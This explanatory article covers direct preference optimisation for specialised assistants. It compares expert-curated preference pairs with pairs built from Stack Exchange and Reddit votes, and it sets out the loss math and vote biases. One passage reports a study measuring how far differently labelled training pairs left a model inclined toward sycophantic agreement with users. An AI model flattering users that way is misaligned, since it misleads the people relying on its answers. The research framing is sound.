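# Expert-curated data or forum data for training specialised assistants with direct preference optimisation

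## Preference pairs and how direct preference optimisation learns from them

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning, and developers now use it for general chat assistants and specialised ones in fields such as medicine.

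Suppose a team wants to train a medical assistant with direct preference optimisation. It can pay physicians to compare answers, which on an ordinary budget yields a few thousand pairs. Or it can scrape several hundred thousand pairs from a public forum such as Stack Exchange or Reddit, where users have already voted on one another's answers, for little more than the cost of the download. The physicians' pairs are called expert-curated data, meaning that people qualified in the domain wrote, ranked or checked them, and the scraped pairs are called forum data. The training method doesn't use the credentials of the people behind a pair. It uses only a question, two answers and a label, so any advantage the physicians have must reach the model through those inputs.

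### Imitation and comparison

A language model gives a probability to every possible continuation of a text. For a model with parameters $\theta$, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the answer $y$ after the question $x$. The model produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers word by word. The loss, which is the number that training pushes down, is for a single example

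$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The loss in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) falls as the answer becomes more probable. SFT's weakness is that it treats every answer in the set as one to copy, with no examples of what to avoid. Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with a misconception that half the population holds. A good model should know about the misconception, since users will bring it up, but should not repeat it in half of its answers.

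A preference pair consists of a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Direct preference optimization* uses the example of a question about how cold San Francisco is today. The preferred answer gives the day's high and low, while the rejected one says only that it is not particularly cold. Neither answer is false, but training on this pair teaches the model that the specific one is better, which SFT on either answer alone could not do. Comparisons are also practical when experts are paid by the hour because, as Rafailov and colleagues note, people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one.

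### From a choice to a loss

To learn from choices one needs some account of how choices come about. DPO takes the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a judge choosing answer 1 over answer 2 is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

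Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores three points higher has about a 95% chance. The model therefore allows for the worse answer sometimes being preferred. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

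Before DPO, the standard way to use such choices was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two steps after SFT. Developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, to give the preferred answer in each pair a higher score than the rejected one. They then have the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to make high-scoring answers more frequent. A penalty with strength $\beta$ keeps the language model close to a reference model, a frozen copy made before reinforcement learning began. This preserves variety in the answers and keeps them close to the kind of text that the reward model scores accurately.

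Classic RLHF is cumbersome. It keeps four models in memory at once, whereas DPO keeps two, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

The saving comes from a piece of algebra. The reinforcement learning step has an exact solution on paper: the best model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Rafailov and colleagues read this relation backwards. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, and let $m(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the movement of an answer, which measures how far its log-probability has shifted since DPO began. When $\pi_\theta$ is that best model, the score of any answer must be

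$$r(x,y) = \beta\,m(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every answer that the model could possibly give, which is impractical to compute. But it depends only on the question. The two answers in a pair share their question, so when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference of their scores, $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left consists of probabilities that can be read straight off the two models. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the winner and the loser), the DPO loss for one pair is

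$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,m(y_w) - \beta\,m(y_l)\Big),$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The movement $m$ is positive if the answer has become more probable than it was under the reference model and negative if it has become less so. The expression in the large brackets is the margin, that is, the movement of the preferred answer minus the movement of the rejected one, multiplied by $\beta$. A wide positive margin gives a small loss.

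Direct preference optimisation uses no separate reward model, and the model generates no new text during training. Since the reference model never changes, its probabilities can be computed once before training. This cuts peak memory by about half, according to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training.

A larger $\beta$ makes training more cautious because it multiplies the margin, so the model has to change less to satisfy each pair. For the formula to assign a 95% chance to the preferred answer, the margin after multiplication must reach about 2.9. This requires the two log-probabilities to move apart by 29 if $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by 6 if $\beta$ is 0.5. At the higher value, the pair therefore stops having much effect on training while the model is still near its starting point. OpenAI accepts values from 0 to 2 and describes high ones as conservative. The usual range is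 0.1 to 0.5, according to the paper on *DxDirector*, a language model for clinical diagnosis whose training used a variant of the DPO loss.

### What a single pair does to the model

The gradient of the loss shows how one pair changes the parameters. Write $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for $\beta$ times the movement of the preferred and the rejected answer. Then

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big).$$

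Training steps against the gradient, so the part in large brackets pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that scales this push, and Lambert describes it as "how wrong" the model is about the pair. It is close to 1 when the model has the two answers in the wrong order by a wide margin, and close to 0 when it has them in the right order by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this weight can make the model degenerate.

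If $\beta = 0.1$ and, partway through training, the preferred answer's log-probability has risen by 2 relative to the reference model while the rejected answer's has fallen by 1, the margin is $0.1 \times (2-(-1)) = 0.3$. The loss is $-\log\sigma(0.3)$, about 0.554, and the weight is $\sigma(-0.3)$, about 0.426. If the label were reversed, the two answers would swap positions in the formula, and the margin would be $0.1 \times (-1-2) = -0.3$.

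| Situation ($\beta = 0.1$) | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, nothing has moved | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Preferred answer up 2, rejected answer down 1 | 0.3 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| Same two answers, labels swapped | −0.3 | 0.854 | 0.574 |

The swapped pair pushes about 35% harder than the correct one, and in the opposite direction. With $\beta = 0.5$, the contrast is much sharper, with weights of 0.182 for the correct pair and 0.818 for the swapped one. The stronger push is useful if the model had learned something false and the pair corrects it. It is unwelcome if the model was right and the pair is label noise, meaning that the answer marked as better is actually worse. The formula treats both cases the same way. Xiao and colleagues add that in RLHF a separate reward model can smooth over some wrong labels, whereas DPO has no such buffer and is highly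 sensitive to them.

The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, so it can improve even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the log-probability of the preferred answer in the example had fallen by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 4, the margin would again be 0.3 and the loss again 0.554. Lambert points out that this can happen in real training runs.

The label also records only which answer was preferred, not how strongly. The standard DPO loss therefore treats a forum pair with 400 votes against 2 the same way as a pair with 12 against 11. Similarly, a physician who rejects an answer because it contains a dangerous dose provides the same kind of label as one who rejects an answer for being a little long-winded. Some variants of DPO add a term for the strength of a preference.

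### Whose answers the pairs contain

In Rafailov and colleagues' recipe, the reference model generates both answers and people then label them. Answers sampled from the model being trained are on-policy data ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model that acts), while answers from people or other models are off-policy. A fixed set of pairs is strictly on-policy only at the start of training, because the model's answers change as it learns. Some online variants of DPO therefore sample new answers during training.

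Even when the preference label is correct, it can matter who wrote the answers. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual explanation, which is that DPO learns from the contrast between answers, and on-policy answers focus that contrast on text the model would actually produce. This is plausible because a rise of 2 in log-probability multiplies an answer's probability by about 7.4, which makes a visible difference for a kind of answer the model gives occasionally but hardly any for one it practically never gives. However, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) cites findings that relying heavily on on-policy data can make training unstable and hurt performance.

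For the team with the medical assistant, forum answers are always off-policy, but expert data can be either. Answers that physicians write themselves are off-policy, while pairs made by having physicians rank the team's own model's answers are on-policy. If these on-policy pairs work better than forum data, the improvement may come partly from using the model's own answers as well as from the physicians' medical knowledge.

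Teams that use outside answers can bring the reference model closer to them by running SFT on the preferred answers first, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend. OpenAI's guide recommends much the same order. According to the 2026 survey *Large Language Model Post-Training*, DPO is still worth running after SFT because it refines the ranking among behaviours that SFT has already made available. On this account, DPO is a poor way to teach a model medicine from scratch, but it can help the model choose well among answers it can already give.

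### DPO beside reinforcement learning in 2026

DPO did better than PPO in the original experiments, which used models with at most 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones about 61% of the time (its win rate), compared with 57% for PPO. PPO did slightly better in later, broader tests. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with each method on five sets of preference pairs, and PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher across 11 benchmarks.

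Lambert says in the lecture that DPO is a path to a "good/solid model, but not to the best model". He thinks most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. Recent recipes show that DPO has become one optional stage among several. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model trained with a short DPO run between distillation (learning from a larger model's outputs) and reinforcement learning. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports SFT followed by 200 steps of reinforcement learning, with no DPO. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model's developers chose reinforcement learning because a program could check the answer to every training question.

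That last reason shows where preference pairs remain useful. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) says that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches judgement against a program. A unit test can check whether code runs, but no program can determine whether a reply to a frightened patient was any good, so training has to rely on someone's preference. Preferences can also be used without DPO. *Enhancing Fitness Intelligence through Domain-Specific LLM Post-Training* (2026) used experts' preferences to train a reward model for open-ended tasks such as nutrition plans, then ran reinforcement learning against it. Both approaches raise the same question of where to get good pairs.

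OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning platform, a convenient way to run DPO. According to the company's *Deprecations*, the platform stopped accepting new organisations on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

### Four meanings of "curated"

Writers use the word "curated" to describe at least four separate things: who wrote the answers, who ranked them, who filtered the set afterwards, or how recent the material is. A data set can be excellent in one of these respects and poor in the others. For example, a physician may correctly rank two answers that an amateur wrote. A specialist may remove the dangerous pairs from a set of forum data, but the remaining answers and votes still come from amateurs. A panel of consultants may have carefully written and ranked every pair eight years ago, under treatment guidelines that no longer apply.

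The confusion is easy to find in print. *Decoding large language models for radiology*, a review for radiologists, explains that in DPO human experts evaluate pairs of outputs and label their preference. But its example is a study that trained a model for writing radiology reports on "GPT-4-curated preference pairs". GPT-4's curation may have worked well for stopping the model from inventing references to earlier scans, but the study provides no evidence about the value of radiologists' judgement.

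Ivison and colleagues observe that the answers and the rankings can each come from people, from models or from votes on public posts. Some pairs are labelled without any ranking, according to which model wrote each answer. Olmo 3, an openly documented model, was trained partly on 125,000 pairs in which a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compared these pairs with another part of the Olmo 3 data, for which a GPT model had acted as judge. Training on the judged pairs alone left the model less inclined to agree with users sycophantically than training on the author-labelled pairs alone. The judged answers also came from a pool of 23 models rather than two, so the difference may not be due to the judge.

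Most comparisons between data sources also change the questions and answers, and usually the number of pairs. In the tests by Ivison and colleagues, the starting model averaged 56.8 points. DPO on HelpSteer, a set of 9,270 pairs with ratings by human annotators, raised the average to 58.0, while DPO on 500,000 pairs from Stack Exchange raised it to 57.8. The smaller set's similar result can't be credited to careful annotation alone, because the two sets contain different questions and answers, and HelpSteer's annotators scored several aspects of each answer separately. When the same researchers cut the Stack Exchange set to 60,908 pairs, the average dropped to 56.7, slightly below the starting point. Changing only the size of the set moved the result by 1.1 points, more than five times the gap between the two sources. To isolate the effect of expertise, an experimenter would have to keep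 the questions, answers and number of pairs the same, and have physicians re-rank the answers that forum users had voted on.

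## How forum votes become training pairs, and what models learn from them

Forum users vote on one answer at a time, and whoever builds the data set later turns the vote totals into comparisons between pairs of answers. On the LaTeX board of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, a user asked how to make a typesetting package colour the names of their own C++ types. One reply suggested editing the source code of the highlighting library, warned of the drawbacks, and got 14 votes. Another suggested writing a separate lexer (the component that recognises keywords), linked to some instructions, and got 4 votes. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows these replies as an example of its training data, with the 14-vote reply preferred and the 4-vote reply rejected. The separate lexer may well be the tidier solution, but the reply suggesting it was only a sentence long,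 and we can't tell from the vote totals whether readers disliked the idea, found the reply too thin, or never scrolled down to it.

### From a thread to a pair

Turning forum votes into training pairs starts with choosing questions. The Stanford Human Preferences set (SHP), last updated in 2023, has 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, which are Reddit's topic forums. Its builders picked large subreddits where people ask for help and where replies should rest on something more objective than personal experience. They kept posts with a score of at least 10 (on Reddit, upvotes minus downvotes, plus one) and left out edited posts. Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than a subreddit's top 1,000 posts, so the builders started with those and searched the site for similar ones. The resulting set leans towards popular questions and forums. A team building a medical assistant would find 7,219 pairs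 from r/AskDocs, where people ask doctors medical questions, but 47,647 from r/AskBaking.

Next, the builder picks two answers to each question. A thread with ten eligible answers contains 45 possible pairs, so a few busy threads could dominate training. The Stanford researchers took at most 50 comments from each post. Hugging Face's *StackExchange Paired*, a ready-to-train version of the Stack Exchange preference set, has at most ten pairs per question. Wang and colleagues drew two answers at random. Many questions drop out here because most Stack Exchange posts have only one reply.

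The preferred answer is normally the one with more votes, but small differences in the rule can reverse the label. An early study at the AI company Anthropic, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), gave a Stack Exchange answer with $v$ votes the score

$$s = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1+v)\big) + a,$$

where $a$ is 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer and 0 otherwise. Answers with negative totals got −1. The researchers then sampled two answers with different scores. Wang and colleagues instead count acceptance as one extra vote. Suppose an accepted answer has 7 votes and an unaccepted one has 10. The 2021 formula favours the accepted answer by 4 to 3, while the 2025 rule favours the other by 10 to 8. The same two answers therefore form a pair with the opposite label. The logarithm also removes close calls. Answers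 with 12 and 11 votes both score 4 and form no pair, whereas the 2025 rule prefers the one with 12.

Filtering can remove most of a forum's data. Kahl, Buz and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Cannot (Yet) Match the Specificity and Simplicity of Online Finance Communities*, built SocialFinanceQA from 15 subreddits, most of them about finance. They started with 7.4 million posts and 82.6 million comments from 2008 to 2022, and kept posts that asked a question, had at least three comments and cleared a vote threshold for their subreddit. The preferred answer had to score at least 10 points more than the rejected one, and the rejected one could score no more than 3. This produced 61,610 pairs. Two classifiers for offensive language removed about 6% of them, and a limit of 1,024 tokens, which the researchers imposed because they had limited computing power, removed another 7%. The final set has 53,561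 pairs, roughly one for every 1,500 comments.

After filtering, the trading forum r/wallstreetbets supplied only 3,155 of the 61,610 pairs, although it had 26 million comments. The forum r/personalfinance had half as many comments but supplied 37,818 pairs. A model trained on SocialFinanceQA therefore learns mostly from questions about debt, credit cards and retirement.

| Data set | Forum | Rule for the preferred answer | Training pairs |
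|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Stack Exchange | Higher rounded logarithm of votes, plus 1 for acceptance | 5.8 million |
| Askell and colleagues | Reddit | More upvotes | 1.1 million |
| Hugging Face | Stack Exchange | Better rating | Over 10 million |
| Stanford (SHP) | 18 subreddits | Higher score despite later posting | 385,563, including test pairs |
| Kahl and colleagues | 15 subreddits | At least 10 points more than an answer scoring 3 or less | 53,561, including test pairs |
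| Wang and colleagues | Stack Exchange | More upvotes minus downvotes, with acceptance as one vote | About 15 million |

A successor to SHP, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange to Reddit and has more than a million entries.

### What votes measure besides correctness

An early answer has more time to collect votes, and those votes move it up the page, where more people see it. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found in experiments that moving an answer up one place could almost double its chance of being chosen, depending on how many answers were visible. It concluded that position, rather than quality, is a major factor in an answer's popularity. Quality still seems to have mattered, since one method of combining people's choices identified the same popular answers regardless of how many were displayed.

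Votes also influence later votes. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) ran a program on Reddit from September 2013 to January 2014. Every two minutes it picked a new comment and, at random, gave it an upvote, a downvote or nothing. Four days later the researchers recorded the comment's score, leaving out their own vote. Across 96,486 comments, a random downvote lowered the final score by 37.4% on average. A random upvote had no clear effect on comments, but it raised the scores of posts by 11% in a parallel experiment.

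The comments in this experiment came from fast-rising front-page threads, so the effect could be smaller or larger in an advice forum. But the answers in Reddit preference pairs are also comments, and if the effect on them is comparably strong, one careless downvote in the first hour could decide which of two similar answers becomes the preferred one.

On Stack Exchange, the person who asked the question can also mark one answer as accepted. Both formulas above reward acceptance, but it may not be the best guide to quality. *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016) analysed five years of activity in 250 Stack Exchange communities and found that people appear to rely on simple rules of thumb, especially when there are many answers to read. Askers seem to do this more than voters, perhaps because users need some reputation on the site before they can vote. On questions with many answers, people were also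 more likely to vote for an answer after it was accepted than before, so the formulas may partly count the same decision twice.

The Stanford researchers used posting times to correct for early exposure. They kept a pair only if the preferred comment came later than the rejected one and still had a higher score. They discarded pairs in which the earlier comment was ahead, because its lead might have come from the extra time on the page. (One line in the dataset's documentation reverses this order by mistake, but the rest is consistent with the rule as described here.) The rule can't correct for herding. Reddit scores are public, and the researchers warn that people voting independently might have reached a different result.

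The selection rules that Kahl and colleagues list for SocialFinanceQA include no such check on timing. This matters most for the rejected answers, all of which have scores of 3 or less. Some were surely poor, but others may have arrived after most readers had left. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. A low score is therefore weak evidence that anyone thought an answer was bad. DPO nevertheless lowers the probability of a good answer that nobody saw, just as it does for a bad answer that many people saw.

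Humour and agreement with the community are harder to measure, and none of these experiments isolated them, but the make-up of the data sets gives some idea of their influence. About 19% of the pairs in SHP come from r/ChangeMyView, where users argue against someone's stated opinion, and r/AskScienceFiction, where they explain events in fictional worlds. Votes there reward persuasion or invention as much as accuracy. In SocialFinanceQA, a classifier flagged 36% of the answers from r/wallstreetbets as offensive, compared with 3% from r/personalfinance. These answers had all outscored a rival by at least 10 points, so offensive language evidently didn't stop the forum's users from upvoting them.

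The Stanford researchers say that the preferred comment in a pair is not necessarily the more factual one, and that most comments give no source. An answer can also keep its votes after it becomes outdated.

### Three forums compared on one model

Despite all this, vote totals carry a good deal of information. Wang and colleagues collected 800,000 pairs each from Stack Exchange, Reddit and the general question-and-answer site Quora. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on each set to produce reward models, not assistants trained with DPO. They tested the reward models on benchmarks of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The figures are the percentages of pairs that each model ranked correctly, so guessing would give about 50.

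| Benchmark | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics board only | Reddit | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat users' choices (PPE-Human) | 62.8 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Checkable answers (PPE-Objective) | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-4 labels with human checks (RMB) | 76.7 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 66.1 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 77.0 | 69.0 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.7 | 60.9 |

Stack Exchange came first of the three forums on every benchmark. Reddit was 8 points ahead of Quora on RewardBench but nearly 7 points behind on RMB. The amount of data and the starting model were the same for all three, so "forum data" is too broad a category to predict how well a model will do.

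Wang and colleagues attribute the lead to Stack Exchange's stricter moderation, which fits their finding that filtering helped Quora far more. The comparison can't prove this, because the forums also differ in topics, users and answer length. Topic seems to matter little, since models trained only on the mathematics board or only on programming questions did about as well as one trained on the whole network.

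The Stanford researchers advise taking a specialised assistant's training pairs from its own field. They report that a model trained on one subreddit's votes does poorly on an unrelated one, giving cooking and cars as an example. The results of Wang and colleagues might suggest otherwise, but they are compatible with this advice because the tests were different. Predicting which comment car enthusiasts will vote for requires knowledge of that group, whereas most of the benchmarks in the table test general chat, mathematics, code and safety. None of them is devoted to medicine, counselling or finance.

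Wider vote gaps did not always produce better models. Wang and colleagues grouped Stack Exchange pairs by the difference in votes and trained a model on each group. The model trained on gaps of one or two votes scored 79.9 on RewardBench, compared with 84 to 86 for those trained on wider gaps, but it had the best score of all on RM-Bench. One possible reason is that most Stack Exchange replies get fewer than 10 upvotes, so a gap of two can be a clear lead on a question with few votes.

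### What 15 million pairs improve

Because Stack Exchange data had done best, Wang and colleagues collected as many pairs from it as they could, about 15 million, and trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They measured the loss on pairs from outside the forum during training.

The models got steadily better at detecting flawed answers at every size. The tests used answers with planted factual errors and well-written answers that were off-topic or incomplete. This is encouraging because a model that had learned only to score confident prose highly would fail these tests.

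Models got better at judging answers to questions with a definite solution only if they were large enough. The smallest model did not improve on any of the six tests, which covered code, mathematics, knowledge and following instructions. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on some and got worse on others, including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The largest improved on all six. A team on an ordinary budget is more likely to train a model the size of the two smaller ones, and more votes alone are unlikely to make such a model a better judge of facts.

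Agreement with subjective preferences didn't improve with more data at any model size. The labels in these tests came from users of Chatbot Arena (a site where people compare chatbots), from trained annotators following written guidelines, or from GPT-4. The loss soon levelled off or rose, so millions of additional votes brought the models no closer to the trained annotators' judgement. This is relevant to a counselling assistant because much of what makes its answers good can't be checked against a correct solution.

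Length is part of the explanation. Longer Stack Exchange answers tend to get slightly more votes, and the reward models at first exaggerated this tendency. Early in training, their accuracy was 82% on pairs where the preferred answer was longer but 57% where it was shorter. The second figure then rose slowly while the first held steady, so the models became less dependent on length. Many chat users and AI judges favour long answers, so a model that relies less on length looks worse on their labels. When the researchers corrected for length and formatting, the largest model beat the 7-billion-parameter one on the human labels, but more training data still didn't help.

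Some of the subjective labels are wrong. In one example from Chatbot Arena, the user preferred a false mathematical proof to a correct counterexample, but the forum-trained model ranked the counterexample higher.

Askell and colleagues ran into a similar problem in 2021. A model trained only on comparisons between forum answers transferred badly to other tasks, and they suspected it was relying on trivial features such as length. Transfer improved when they also trained the model to imitate the preferred answer. They were training preference models rather than assistants, but the result is consistent with the usual practice of running SFT before DPO.

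Forum votes can train an assistant through a reward model as well as through DPO. Hugging Face's *Using LLaMA models with TRL* describes a recipe in which a model first learns to imitate Stack Exchange answers. A reward model then learns from 100,000 vote-ranked pairs and is used for reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues applied this idea to QwQ-32B, a 2025 model. They trained two reward models on the same private preference data, one of them starting from a model already trained on Stack Exchange, and used each for reinforcement learning. With the forum-trained start, QwQ-32B's score rose from 56.6 to 64.5 on an in-house coding test and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing, but barely changed on the public AlpacaEval benchmark (90.9 to 91.0). Here the forum votes supplemented other preference data.

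### A financial assistant trained on Reddit votes

Specialised assistants trained with DPO directly on forum votes appear to be rare. Two of the most detailed studies date from 2024 and use models that are now old. In one of them, Kahl and colleagues trained four 7-billion-parameter models on SocialFinanceQA. Llama-2 and Mistral were base models, trained only to continue text, while Llama-2-Chat and Zephyr had already been trained as assistants. Human raters scored the answers for relevance, specificity, simplicity, helpfulness and objectivity, and the table gives the sum of the five scores.

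| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT, then DPO | DPO alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 9.8 | 18.7 | 19.5 | – |
| Mistral | 14.3 | 19.9 | 20.5 | – |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.7 | 18.9 | 18.4 | 19.5 |
| Zephyr | 20.7 | 19.2 | 20.3 | 21.1 |

The rating for Llama-2 doubled, but SFT accounts for about 9 of the 9.7 points gained, and the votes were used in SFT only to select the answers. The doubling is also weak evidence for forum data in particular, because the starting point was very low. The untrained base models often produced long lists of unrelated words, so almost any set of sensible answers would have helped them a great deal.

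The two models with prior assistant training are a better guide to what a team would get today, since few teams would now start from a model that can't answer questions. Llama-2-Chat got worse with SFT and worse again with DPO. Zephyr gained 0.4 points from DPO alone. Its answers became more specific and simpler, which added 1.4 points, but it lost about 1.0 across relevance, helpfulness and objectivity. Its average answer also fell from 14 sentences to 8, closer to the 6 of a preferred Reddit answer. Most of these changes seem to be shifts towards the forum's style.

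These small differences rest on little evidence. Four of the paper's authors, who had also built the data set, rated 800 answers, 50 for each version of each model, without knowing which model had written them. The researchers also stopped DPO early because of its cost, so longer training might have had a larger effect.

Scores from an AI judge, Gemini Pro, differed from the human raters' on several points. Gemini rated Zephyr lower after DPO alone (20.9, down from 21.4), where the human raters had seen an improvement. In its scores for Llama-2, most of the gain came from DPO (3.0 points, compared with 1.0 from SFT). It gave the preferred Reddit answers 16.8, well below the 21.4 it gave Llama-2-Chat before any training on Reddit. The human raters gave these answers 21.2, higher than any model. Kahl and colleagues suspect that Gemini favours long answers and text written by language models.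 That seems likely, but they may be biased towards the Reddit answers themselves, having spent months collecting them.

Both the human raters and Gemini scored Reddit's preferred answers about 2 points higher than its rejected ones, so the votes were informative on average. The rejected answers weren't bad, though, as the human raters gave them 19.2, nearly as much as Llama-2-Chat's original answers. A more serious gap for a financial assistant is that none of the five criteria measures whether the advice is correct. "Helpfulness", for instance, means being friendly and polite.

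### Whether historical facts get through

Hoffbauer, Sawicki and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Acquisition through Continued Pretraining is Difficult*, measured correctness using r/AskHistorians, one of the best-moderated forums on Reddit, where moderators enforce strict rules and users expect sources. The researchers collected posts from 2011 to 2022 and removed unpopular and unsuitable questions, which left 34,631 questions and 100,429 answers. They trained Zephyr on these with SFT and then DPO. To test the model, they rephrased each of 100 facts from the training data as a short question and had the model complete an answer in which only the key fact was missing.

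| Version of Zephyr | Facts correct (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 31 |
| After SFT | 29 |
| After SFT and DPO | 28 |
| After ten passes over only the discussions behind the test | 49 |

A drop from 31 to 28 correct answers out of 100 could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that forum training destroys knowledge. But the training data contained the facts, so a useful method of teaching them should have clearly raised the score. Even when the researchers deliberately overtrained the model on the relevant discussions, it got fewer than half right.

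They considered whether the problem was LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by updating only a small set of additional parameters. But fully training a smaller model, phi-1.5, raised its score only from 8 to 9. This supports the view from the previous section that preference training mainly helps a model choose among answers it can already give. It also limits what better data could achieve, since the test would have been just as hard if professional historians had written every answer.

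The model did pick up the forum's style. It became better at predicting r/AskHistorians text, and its answers became longer, whereas those of the models trained on the finance forums' brief replies had mostly become shorter. The average toxicity score of its answers also rose from 0.10 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, above the original Reddit answers' average of 0.20.

Three human judges and GPT-4 both preferred the original Zephyr's answers to the trained model's. GPT-4 chose the forum's own answers over Zephyr's in 54 of 100 cases, so bad forum answers don't obviously explain the result. Hoffbauer and colleagues suggest that the many authors on Reddit write too differently from one another for a model to learn a coherent style. The trained model often began with "I think", whereas the original Zephyr had answered directly and listed its arguments.

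## How experts produce preference data, and what models learn from it

Doctors' answers aren't always worth imitating. Doctors who reply to patients' questions on public websites tend to be brief. When one patient's ruptured eardrum had healed but still hurt, the doctor said only that an eardrum heals the way cut skin does. In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, Tsai and Chen (2025) used such replies as the rejected answers in their preference pairs. For the preferred answers, they had a language model rewrite the replies to soothe the patient while keeping the medical content. DPO on these pairs raised the emotional warmth of a small Llama model's answers from 0.54 to 0.67, as scored by another model, while SFT on the rewrites reached 0.64. The DPO model's answers shared less wording with the doctors' original replies than the SFT model's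 did, which may mean that they lost some medical content or only that they phrased it differently.

### Four jobs for an expert

Experts can write answers, rank a model's answers, correct them, or write criteria that an AI judge then applies. Writing an answer takes the most time and supplies only half of a preference pair, since someone still has to find a rejected answer. Multiple-choice exam questions avoid this problem because they already include one correct answer and several wrong ones. *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used questions from medical board exams and paired each correct answer with a wrong one picked at random. But multiple-choice options don't show how to explain a diagnosis to a patient.

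Ranking answers is quicker than writing them, and a ranking of five answers gives ten pairs. For *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) paid two psychotherapists $1,500 each, or about $60 an hour. Each therapist made roughly 400 comparisons, judging seven qualities as well as the answer overall, and also scored some answers individually. A comparison therefore cost just under $4. At that rate, one therapist's verdict on each of the project's 34,329 training pairs would have cost about $129,000. Experts who rank answers can only choose from what the models have written, so if both answers in a pair contain the same mistake, neither choice corrects it.

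Correcting an answer takes longer than ranking answers, because the expert has to read closely and fix the errors, and each correction yields one pair. But that pair can be unusually informative, because it concentrates training on the mistake. Suppose a model recommends 500 mg of a drug and a physician changes the figure to 50 mg. The original becomes the rejected answer and the corrected version the preferred one. The two answers are identical up to the changed number, so the tokens before it have the same probabilities in both and cancel when DPO subtracts one answer's change in log-probability from the other's. The margin therefore depends only on the number and the text after it. However, an expert who corrects an answer will often keep its structure and emphasis, even where a fresh answer would have been better.

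Expert time goes furthest when a few specialists write criteria for a good answer, which an AI judge can then use to score tens of thousands of answers. The method fails if the judge doesn't follow the criteria. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, cites studies in which more detailed instructions made little difference to AI judges' performance. This suggests that the judges rely heavily on built-in standards of quality. Researchers can also mean quite different things by even a familiar criterion such as "hallucination rate", so the specialists have to define their terms.

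### Counselling pairs scored on seven principles

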